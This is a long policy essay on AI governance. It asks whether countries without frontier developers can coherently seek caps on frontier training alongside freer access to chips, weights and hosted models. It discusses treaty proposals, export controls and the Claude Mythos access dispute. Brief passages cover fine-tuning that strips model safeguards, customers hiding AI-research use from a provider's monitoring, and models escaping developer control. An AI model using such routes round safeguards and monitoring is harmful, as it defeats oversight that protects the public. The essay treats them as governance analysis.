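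The sources of influence that Abungu and colleagues identified in 2023 are weaker than market size. A country can forbid dangerous training in its data centres, but the developer can then rent data centres elsewhere. Developers can also partly replace human raters by having an AI system judge a model's answers against written principles, a method the CIGI paper itself describes. The coalition of middle powers would have more influence, but the United States could still press its members one at a time, threatening some and offering others better access.

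Enforcement matters less if the developers' own governments come to want a limit. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, there is a range of conditions in which both rivals prefer a joint pause to a race, and only the fear that the other will cheat keeps each from pausing. Outsiders could reduce that fear by supplying inspectors and testing centres that neither rival controls. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting alone cannot write binding treaties for frontier laboratories but can build the machinery that such treaties need. OpenAI has proposed common limits without naming anyone to check compliance, so outsiders could fill that role.

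Timing may also matter. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank whose work Schwab and colleagues cite, expect serious global coordination to become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The Medicare breach crossed a border but was too small to qualify. If a larger crisis comes, governments that have already agreed on a draft limit and a way to check compliance will have a proposal ready.

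## The case for putting access first

Preparing a draft limit takes diplomats, lawyers and engineers, and poor countries are short of all three. Malawi's government might assign the few it has to work on cheaper chips, better internet connections and a model that handles Chichewa, and leave training limits to richer states. It might also oppose such limits if it expected the country to lose something from them. In the worked example above, the frontier step was worth only 10 to the non-developing state. A government that puts access first thinks this figure is far too low, or that the 2% estimate for the chance of disaster is too high.

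### Growth and services

In a country with too few doctors and teachers, going without useful AI does harm every year, and officials can count some of it. The harm from a frontier model that escapes control is a forecast, and experts disagree about it. A finance minister may reasonably give more weight to the harm that looks certain.

The growth estimates for poorer countries are too modest to fully support this argument. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The result depends on how much of a country's economy lies in sectors that AI affects, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the technology and data. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. According to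 the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, a country needs connectivity, computing power, relevant data and skills before it can benefit much.

Many countries do not meet these conditions. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) cites UN figures showing that 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 94% in high-income ones. Closing the digital divide by 2030 would take $2.6 to 2.8 trillion in investment. Danish also warns that adopting AI may destroy jobs without raising productivity. The lost growth is therefore less certain than it first appears, and in the poorest countries a shortage of electricity or broadband may hold growth back more than any rule about models.

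Suppose that AI would raise a country's output by 3% over ten years, adding 0.3 points each year. A rule that delays these gains by one year would leave output about 0.3% lower in each of the ten years, for a total loss of 3% of one year's output. If the delay also lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than 150% of a year's output (3% ÷ 0.02). A terrible pandemic might cost that much, but most cyberattacks would not.

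A limit on building, however, delays only the gains that require models above the limit. If those gains are a third of the total, the delay costs 1% of a year's output instead of 3%, and the break-even point falls to a disaster costing half a year's output. The result depends most on this share, which is probably small for poorer countries in the near term. A model that can already read a chest X-ray or explain fractions in Hausa remains just as useful if OpenAI has to wait before training a stronger one.

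The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a similar view. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel considers the economy-wide productivity gains of frontier models uncertain. It advises that countries can build narrow systems for particular tasks or adapt open-weight models with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It also wants effective guardrails on frontier models. The panel published this advice the day before a UN summit on AI safety that Barbados, a small state, co-hosted in November 2026. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that, according to Finland's transport ministry, the summit heeded a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

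### What a one-year delay would do to prices

Most poor countries don't buy the newest model when it comes out. They buy models with the same ability later, once the price has fallen a lot. A cap on building could therefore hurt these countries without affecting anything they use today, because it blocks models they would have bought cheaply in a few years.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. A health ministry with a million such questions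 would have paid about $300,000 at the earlier price and $400 at the later one.

If the price of an ability starts at P₀ when a model first reaches it, then after t years it is roughly

P(t) = P₀ ÷ 13^t

A cap that holds the model back for a year delays the whole price curve by a year. On any later date, buyers pay what they would have paid a year earlier without the cap, which is 13 times as much. The ministry's bill is $5,200 on the date it would have been $400. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model would raise the price on a given date by about a third.

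Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later, a difference the average hides. A one-year delay therefore raises prices most for customers who buy early. For a poorer country that typically buys two or three years after the frontier, the delay raises the price on a given date by a factor closer to 5 than to 75.

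Other measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another. Roodman and Bye themselves caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Developers may also be pricing below cost to win customers, so some of the fall could reverse.

The main reply to the argument about delay is that a cap on frontier capability would leave most of this process unaffected. GPT-5.6 Luna made an existing ability cheaper, which such a cap would not forbid. If governments had frozen the frontier at the end of 2026, developers could still have spent 2027 making models of that strength smaller and cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.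 A clinic in Zambia that relies on such models would therefore have kept getting better ones for up to a year after the freeze.

The reply has limits. Developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, so halting work on large models might also slow progress in small ones. A ten-year cap would also deprive the clinic of most of a decade of new abilities, which could include drugs or diagnostic methods that no 2026 model can produce. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to care how long a cap lasts and who can lift it, but much less reason to oppose a short one.

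### Latecomers under a fixed ceiling

Some governments hope to have their own frontier developers one day. If the world caps AI development while only American and Chinese companies are near the cap, India or Nigeria might reach it in ten years and have to stop, even though they did nothing to create the original danger.

A ceiling on capability would help latecomers catch up. The leaders would have to stop at the ceiling while others kept advancing, so the gap would narrow. Without a ceiling, the leaders would keep advancing too, and if AI speeds up AI research, they may advance faster every year. A government whose main fear is permanent dependence on foreign companies could favour a ceiling for that reason alone.

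The worry is better founded when the ceiling is an amount of training compute. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million, which a middle-income government could afford. A ban at 10^26 FLOP would immediately stop a new national laboratory. Established developers have better methods, so they could still train more capable models with the same compute, and they would presumably keep the stronger models they had trained before the ban.

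A ceiling that rises with proof of safety, as in OpenAI's proposal, could also favour established companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ large teams that could prepare such a proof, while a new laboratory in Hanoi would have to build one. Publishing the safety methods, opening shared testing centres and setting a date to review the ceiling would reduce this advantage. Latecomers would have to negotiate for these terms while others were still writing the rule, so staying away from the talks would make the terms harder to secure.

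### The South Centre on technology transfer and open-source AI

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries based in Geneva, argues for access to AI as part of a larger claim about development. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South. It says that most developing countries lack the means to build, govern and benefit from AI, and that they risk depending on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on these countries' own data.

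The South Centre lists seven priorities, none of which would limit what frontier developers may train. Two concern technology directly. The South Centre wants governments to mandate knowledge sharing and technology transfer, along with training and technical help, and to promote open-source AI. It argues that local developers can adapt open-source AI to their own languages and cultures, and that a country using it keeps its sovereignty and avoids "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". The other priorities are control over national data, money for infrastructure through a proposed Global Fund on AI, partnerships to build skills, compatible but not identical rules, and a real part in setting standards, including safety standards.

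Mandatory transfer is a stronger demand than freer access. Lifting an export control only lets a company sell, and the company may still refuse or charge too much. A mandate would require someone to hand over knowledge, which would be a new restriction on the developer. The statement does not specify whether companies or their governments would bear this duty, or whether it would cover closed models' weights. American companies would resist handing over weights, but would probably object less to training engineers or sharing methods for testing a model.

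The South Centre also holds that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion", so lifting export controls alone would not satisfy it. This is close to the IMF's condition about preparedness. Nothing in the Centre's programme conflicts with a ceiling on the most advanced training, although its insistence on "policy space", meaning each country's freedom to choose its own rules, would conflict with a ceiling that came with intrusive inspections or identical national laws. But its request for a part in setting safety standards gives poorer countries a way into the negotiations over frontier limits.

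### Claude Mythos and the governments left out

Access also matters for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting hidden flaws in software, and decided not to release it widely. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could repair the flaws before attackers learned to find them.

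All 11 partners that Anthropic named were American, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, and Britain was the only other country with access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and confirmed that it could carry out complex attacks that no earlier model had completed. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without getting access. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected that a company could restrict access by criteria that were "opaque and unappealable".

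Excluded governments mostly asked for access. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that "all relevant institutions should have access", as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access too, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting with the central bank, the national payments company and CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency. ORF Middle East reports both that meeting and a different reaction from Switzerland, whose financial regulator, FINMA, warned that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would itself be a "systemic risk".

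Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including a small number in India, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). It also offered the European Union access in early June. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept an older preview version. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

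In July, India was still asking for access to Mythos to test its critical digital infrastructure, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). In the meantime, CERT-In used substitutes that offered 60 to 70% of the model's capabilities, according to an estimate in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained controlled access and runs its tests in an isolated environment. The June directive also led the Indian government to plan AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (2026). Limiting a state's access can thus encourage it to build more of its own AI.

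The Mythos case is good evidence that governments want access when a model threatens their banks and power grids, and that they can lose it overnight. It is weaker evidence that they want looser limits on access in general, because a government can ask to be on the list of trusted users and still want the list to be short. Nagel also called for preventing misuse of the technology, and India wanted the model for its own defenders.

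Excluded countries still have some protection, since a bank in Accra gets Microsoft's repair for a Windows flaw with its next update. Software that a country writes for itself, such as a national payments system, is more exposed because Glasswing partners might never examine it. This is the best argument for giving national agencies access, although an agency also needs people who can act on what the model finds. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites Interpol figures from 36 African countries, where AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrime and reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. The article attributes the problem to a lack of readiness.

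A limit on building would deal with the threat earlier. If no developer could train a model with such abilities until most of the world's important software had been repaired, governments would have less need of the model for defence. Restricting foreign access does not stop developers from training such models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development, and that shutting out allies weakens the cooperation a shared crisis would require. The defence argument for access is strongest where nobody expects a limit on building to hold.

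### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every country that uses these methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which the American standards agency NIST designed to withstand future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the flaws.

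The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their statement does not identify the affected algorithms. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that, after a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid. Most other governments apparently had to rely on public announcements, which began with one from the US National Security Agency on 2 December. Because the discovery dates are secret, outsiders cannot tell how long the US government knew before those governments did.

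There are sound reasons for the secrecy. Publishing the methods would help attackers everywhere, and the countries slowest to replace their old cryptography, many of them poor, would suffer most.

Customer access to the companies' products would not have helped, because the models that found the weaknesses were not on sale. A country does not need a frontier model to protect itself, since NIST has published the new standards and anyone may use them. A central bank in Nairobi lacked early warning, and it now needs engineers and money to replace its old systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of both, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had already warned in response to Mythos that rich economies must find a way to help the developing world defend itself, because attackers will use any big weakness in a connected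 financial system. The Next Web reports that she also told governments to budget for repairs and "recognize that patching costs money."

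## The case that the two kinds of limit cannot be separated

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap frontier training, and Washington then dropped its chip export controls to win support for the cap elsewhere. Malaysia and Brazil would face a strict limit on building AI but have unrestricted access to it. Within a few years, they and dozens of other countries might own enough chips to train a model above the cap. The cap would then depend on all of them choosing not to train one, or on somebody checking that they hadn't.

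If that is right, a government cannot coherently ask for a tighter limit on building and a looser limit on access, because free access would undo the limit on building. The worked example above avoided this problem by assuming that selling an older model does not help anyone build the next one.

### How access becomes building

The chips that run a chatbot can also train one. An exporter can ask what a buyer wants them for, but the buyer may later change its mind or resell them. The number of chips a country can have without posing a danger depends on the cap on training compute. The 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 14 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty.

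Weights can save a builder even more. At the chip rents assumed earlier, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million. Someone who downloads the finished weights pays none of that and can go straight to further training. Further training with a thousandth as much computation, 10^23 FLOP, costs about $140,000. MIRI's draft would forbid further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP, so MIRI evidently thinks fairly small additions can matter.

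*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that further training can also remove a model's safeguards at little cost. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Developers cannot recall published weights, and licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly ignored it.

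Each new holder of chips or weights is also one more party that has to keep the limit. If there are n holders, and each independently has a chance p of breaking the limit in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance is about 5% a year with five holders and about 40% with 50. Real holders differ, and Malawi, for example, is unlikely to attempt a frontier training run whatever the exporters do. Under this formula, free access and a firm limit might coexist if inspections lowered p. If they cut it to 0.1%, 50 holders would pose about the same yearly risk as five without inspections.

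Better training methods weaken any fixed limit on computation over time. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cluster of 5,000 chips that seems too small to matter in 2027 would do the work of 45,000 by 2029. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes training general-purpose models much more efficient. Without such a ban, MIRI expects that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it doubts that anyone could or should monitor them.

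Running a finished model can also help build new ones, if the user has it do AI research. MIRI thought the models of August 2025 were too weak for this to matter much, so its draft concentrates on training. It warned that once a model can automate a large part of AI research, governments will also have to control how people run it. This warning has become more relevant now that models write most of the code at the major AI companies. The warning also implies that a cap agreed late needs tighter limits on access than one agreed early.

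A single country's request is not dangerous. Kenya could buy 2,000 chips for its hospitals without noticeably weakening a global cap, but a general rule that lets every buyer have as many chips as it can pay for would weaken it. Each government would do best if it had free access while others did not, but exporters cannot offer that to everyone.

### Three proposals that join the limits

Several plans for controlling frontier AI build this connection into their rules. The mildest, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each member state would regulate training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold meant to rise over time. Developers would notify their government of a planned run and assess its risks, and might later need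 permission to start. An international agency would set common standards and check that members followed them.

The chip agreement gives countries a reason to take part, because members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that would attract AI companies with lax rules as tax havens attract money. A haven could not rely on a stockpile for long, because AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Tracking would start with a registry of who owns each chip. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could largely fill it.

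Under MIRI's draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site and let inspectors verify what it was doing. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need consent from both Washington and Beijing, even when the buyer was a member, because a country could build up a chip industry and then leave the coalition.

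Treaties play a smaller part in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the halt, and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. It relies instead on the threat of sabotage. A state that raced towards superintelligence could expect its rivals to spy on the project, corrupt its training, attack its power supply or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It limits building without a fixed threshold, since a project counts as too dangerous whenever a capable rival thinks it is.

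Sabotage might deter the United States or China, but it is much less likely to deter a terrorist group. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, officials would visit data centres to count the chips, and the chips could stop working if they were taken to an unauthorised country. Governments would also agree never to let anyone publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

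These three plans set very different limits on building, and one has no threshold, yet all three control chips. This is fair evidence that people who try to design an enforceable limit on building soon find that they need a limit on access too. It is not proof, because the designers all started from security concerns, and none set out to see how much access is compatible with a cap.

### What the proposals would ask of Malaysia

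Malaysia has many data centres but no frontier developer. The Secure Chips Agreement would still require it to pass laws governing frontier developers, keep track of its chips and accept audits. Most chip buyers would notice little. Belfield and colleagues estimated that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The proposed agency would also be required to spread the benefits of AI, for instance by helping members with skills and computing infrastructure.

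Belfield acknowledges that critics may call the agreement unfair because it lets some states hold a dangerous capability and forbids others. Large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. Belfield replies that American export controls already affect the whole market and will probably stay, so an agreement that lets a country earn access should be compared with those controls rather than free trade.

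MIRI's draft would require much more. Malaysia would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it to a declared site. It would have to update its register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. It would also have to forbid its scientists from doing certain kinds of AI research. It could recommend changes to the agreement, but only the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could adopt them. Before leaving the agreement, Malaysia would have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

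In return, Malaysia could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and keep running existing models. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. If Malaysia stayed out, members would refuse to sell it AI chips. They would also need authorisation to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. If there were evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force.

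*Superintelligence Strategy* would have Malaysia mainly enforce other countries' licences. The paper gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and secretly sends them on to China. Countries along such routes would have to accept visits, cameras and reports on every resale. Malaysia would have no say in which projects were too dangerous, because rivals able to sabotage them would decide. Any data centres it rented to an American or Chinese company for a frontier project could become targets.

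Joining the two limits could make access easier for some states. Vietnam, which now needs an American licence for advanced chips, could probably buy them more easily under either of the two treaty proposals if it accepted the inspections. A government that objects more to foreign inspectors than to export licences might still refuse those terms.

### How long a cap on today's leaders would last

How widely limits must apply also depends on how quickly others can match the leading companies. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on its index of general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months, so it does not seem to be closing.

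Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) measures the lag in cybersecurity, one of the abilities governments worry about most. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

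Suppose a cap held only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the level of their best public models, while everyone else kept advancing at the same speed. Anyone could download an equally strong model after about four months on Epoch AI's index, or eight to ten months on the private tests, and stronger ones after that. The cap would end the three companies' lead and give the world less than a year of extra time. Researchers at MIRI made a similar estimate in 2025. They thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years.

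These lags measure how fast companies follow, and following may be easier than leading. Followers can read the leaders' published methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. They would lose much of that help if the leaders stopped, so overtaking them might take considerably longer than catching up. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and a cap set at the level of those models would take followers longer to reach.

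The lag is a better argument for widening the limit on building than for restricting customers. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, has its own engineers and chips. A hospital in Nairobi that downloads one of those models does nothing to close the gap. A cap that also covered DeepSeek and the other close followers would deal with most of the problem without affecting any buyer in Kenya. Belfield's plan is weak here because he expects the international agency to consist of American allies, without China. Limits on access matter more for the later question of who could exceed a joint American and Chinese cap, since that depends on where the chips and weights have gone.

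The cybersecurity lag of six to seven months, counted from the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026, would put an open-weight model of similar skill in October or November. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the group reported on 29 October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. But the result suggests that restricting access to one company's model protects other countries for about half a year, unless somebody also limits what developers that are behind build or publish.

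### Access comes in grades

So far, the word "access" has covered several different things. A teacher who asks a hosted model for a lesson plan has access to AI, and so does a company with 100,000 chips and a copy of the weights, but only the company could break a cap on training. The table lists six forms of access, starting with those least useful for building AI.

| Form of access | How far freer access weakens a limit on building | Safeguard that might keep them apart |
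|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Slightly: users can train other models on the answers or use the model for AI research | Identity checks, monitoring for bulk copying, limits on automated AI research |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Slightly more: customers alter the model, but the owner keeps the weights | The owner counts the computation and tests the altered model |
| Open weights well below the frontier | Modestly: holders get a small head start that nobody can take back | Tests before release, including tests with the safeguards removed; a minimum distance from the cap |
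| Chips for running models | Moderately, and more as clusters grow | Slow connections between chips, limits on cluster size, location checks, inspections |
| Open frontier weights | Severely: every holder starts at the cap | None that works after release; the developer can only wait |
| Training-scale clusters | Severely: the owner can train a model above the cap from scratch | Declared sites with permanent inspection, or rented time in a monitored data centre |

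Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest identity checks for hosted access, which would let a verified virologist use abilities closed to a new anonymous account. MIRI's draft would not automatically cut off hosted access even for countries outside the agreement, although it mentions a ban as a further step. The main worry is that a foreign laboratory could use a strong hosted model to speed up its own research. The model's owner may be able to detect this from the pattern of use, but a careful customer could make the work look like ordinary programming.

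Fine-tuning on the owner's servers counts as a training run under MIRI's definitions, but most jobs are tiny. Suppose a health service adapts a model with 100 billion weights to Swahili, using 10 million tokens of medical text. This takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP by the rule of thumb given earlier, less than a thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would start under the draft. The owner can add up a customer's jobs and stop one that grows too large.

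For open weights, the distance from the cap matters most. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP and the published model was trained with 10^25, anyone who wants to train it up to the cap still has to pay for about nine tenths of the computation, roughly $125 million at the rents assumed earlier. If the model was trained with the full 10^26, they pay nothing, and any further training exceeds the cap. The comparison is rough, because a small amount of well-designed reinforcement learning can improve a model more than its cost suggests. Today's best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, which is probably too close to be safe by this standard.

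Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, a system of tiers in which developers may publish the weights of more capable models only after showing they can manage the risks. They note that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A rule that treated them all as "open-weight AI" would restrict much harmless software to stop a few dangerous releases.

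Chips are the hardest case, because a country needs them to run models on its own territory and can use the same chips for training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A cluster with slow connections could therefore run models but be poorly suited to training them. Belfield suggests that exporters could sell chips with built-in limits on networking to countries they would otherwise refuse to supply, and *Superintelligence Strategy* describes chips that need authorisation to switch from running models to training them.

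Neither safeguard can be relied on much yet. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that would resist a government secretly trying to defeat them, and its plan depends on inspectors until then. Researchers are also finding ways to train over slower connections. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of the training time goes to generating attempts at a task, which uses chips in much the same way.

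Allowing small clusters only partly separates limits on building AI from limits on access to it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, so a university or hospital could run a capable model on them. By MIRI's figures, they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about 73 days to reach 10^23, the draft's limit on further training of older models. Even MIRI's strict threshold for inspection therefore would not stop someone with downloaded weights from training a model up to that limit.

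With a cap in place, governments could safely loosen limits on hosted access, fine-tuning on the owner's servers and the release of weights for models well below the frontier. Identity checks would still make sense for models that are dangerous in ordinary use, such as Mythos, but to prevent misuse rather than to enforce the cap. Allowing small clusters for running models is a reasonable risk if somebody keeps count of them. Larger clusters could go to any country that accepts inspection, though for the next few years this means inspectors on site rather than chips that monitor their own use. The cap would not last if governments allowed open frontier weights or uninspected training clusters.

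A government without a frontier developer can therefore ask for a stricter limit on building and for most kinds of access without contradicting itself. It would have to give up the newest open weights and let inspectors into its biggest data centres. If it hopes to train a model beyond the cap one day, looser export rules would not help, because the cap would still forbid it.

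## What governments without frontier developers have said

Governments had several good opportunities in 2026 to ask for both stricter limits on building AI and freer access to it. They discussed AI governance in New York in May and in Geneva in July, at the Security Council and the General Assembly in September, and at a summit on AI safety in November. Developing countries repeatedly asked for access to AI and a part in writing its rules. They said a fair amount about how people should use AI, but very little about how far developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek may go in training it. The few requests for a limit on building AI came mainly from Europe.

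### How much a speech can show

A minister can call for human control over AI without passing a law, spending money or quarrelling with a supplier. India's long effort to get Claude Mythos for its cybersecurity agency is better evidence of what India wants than a statement its ambassador reads in New York, because India was asking for something Washington could refuse.

Statements by a bloc may also misrepresent what individual members want. Diplomats from more than 130 countries negotiate the Group of 77's statements, and they tend to drop whatever a few members dislike. The Group also speaks jointly with China. A cap on frontier training would restrict Chinese companies, and American export controls already restrict their supply of chips. A joint text will therefore probably ask for weaker limits on building AI, and more access to it, than Ghana or Uruguay would alone.

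Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose, with imaginary numbers, that there is an even chance that a particular government wants a cap on frontier training. If it does, it has a 30% chance of getting the cap into its bloc's statement. If it doesn't, the statement will not mention one. When the statement comes out without a cap, the chance that this government wants one falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

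If a bloc statement doesn't ask for a cap, that is only weak evidence that a member government doesn't want one, because the member would have had to persuade its partners to include the request. A minister who speaks for one country at a meeting about frontier risk doesn't have to do this, so national speeches are much better evidence. If there is a 50% chance that a government wants a cap, and a minister whose government wants one would ask for it 80% of the time, a speech without that request lowers the chance to about 17%. But a missing request in either a speech or a bloc statement doesn't show that a government would oppose a cap if somebody else proposed one.

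### The Group of 77 in May 2026

Uruguay's delegation spoke for the Group of 77 and China at two preparatory sessions for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum. On 8 May the Group of 77 (2026) addressed the effects of AI on society and the gap between rich and poor countries. It asked for better access to data, computing resources and "foundational models", which are general-purpose models that others can adapt, and for this access to be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". The AI Diffusion Rule would not have met that standard, since it offered Belgium and Kenya very different terms.

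The Group also objected to measures that "restrict technology flows", though it asked only that governments examine them carefully. It did not name the United States or ask anyone to lift an export control. Some members, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, were negotiating with Washington for chips, so the Group may have needed mild wording to reach agreement.

In the same speech, the Group said, "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." It had just discussed biased algorithms, a lack of transparency, and the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and it went on to ask for safeguards against "discrimination, bias, exclusion and other potential harms". Most of these harms come from how people use a system, and a small model can cause them as easily as a large one. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the dangers of the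 most capable models, so the Group's statement could be mistaken for a request to limit building. "Other potential harms" could include a model that escapes its developer's control, but nothing else in the speech suggests that the diplomats had this in mind.

The sentence still matters because the Group accepted that companies' promises are not enough. A government that accepts this about biased software would find it awkward to argue that OpenAI's voluntary pauses are enough for something more dangerous.

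On 13 May the Group of 77 (2026) addressed "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the natural place to raise frontier training, but spoke mainly about making countries' rules compatible while respecting their sovereignty. It argued that no single model of governance would suit everyone, and that common standards should not demand more than many countries have the capacity to carry out. It asked for human oversight, especially where AI affects people's rights, and for technology on "concessional and preferential terms", meaning for less than a commercial buyer would pay.

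The Group came closest to addressing developers directly when it complained that a few countries and corporations hold most AI capabilities. It wanted private companies to be more accountable and to operate transparently and in line with national and international law. Such a rule could cover what a developer does before releasing a model, but transparency would not stop a training run.

The Group also pointed out that none of the Dialogue's proposed themes covered the energy, water and minerals that data centres consume, and it did not want poorer countries to bear an unfair share of the environmental damage. A strict rule on water or electricity use would slow the construction of data centres and so limit the building of AI, but it would apply equally to a cluster running a dangerous experiment and one running a weather model.

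### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

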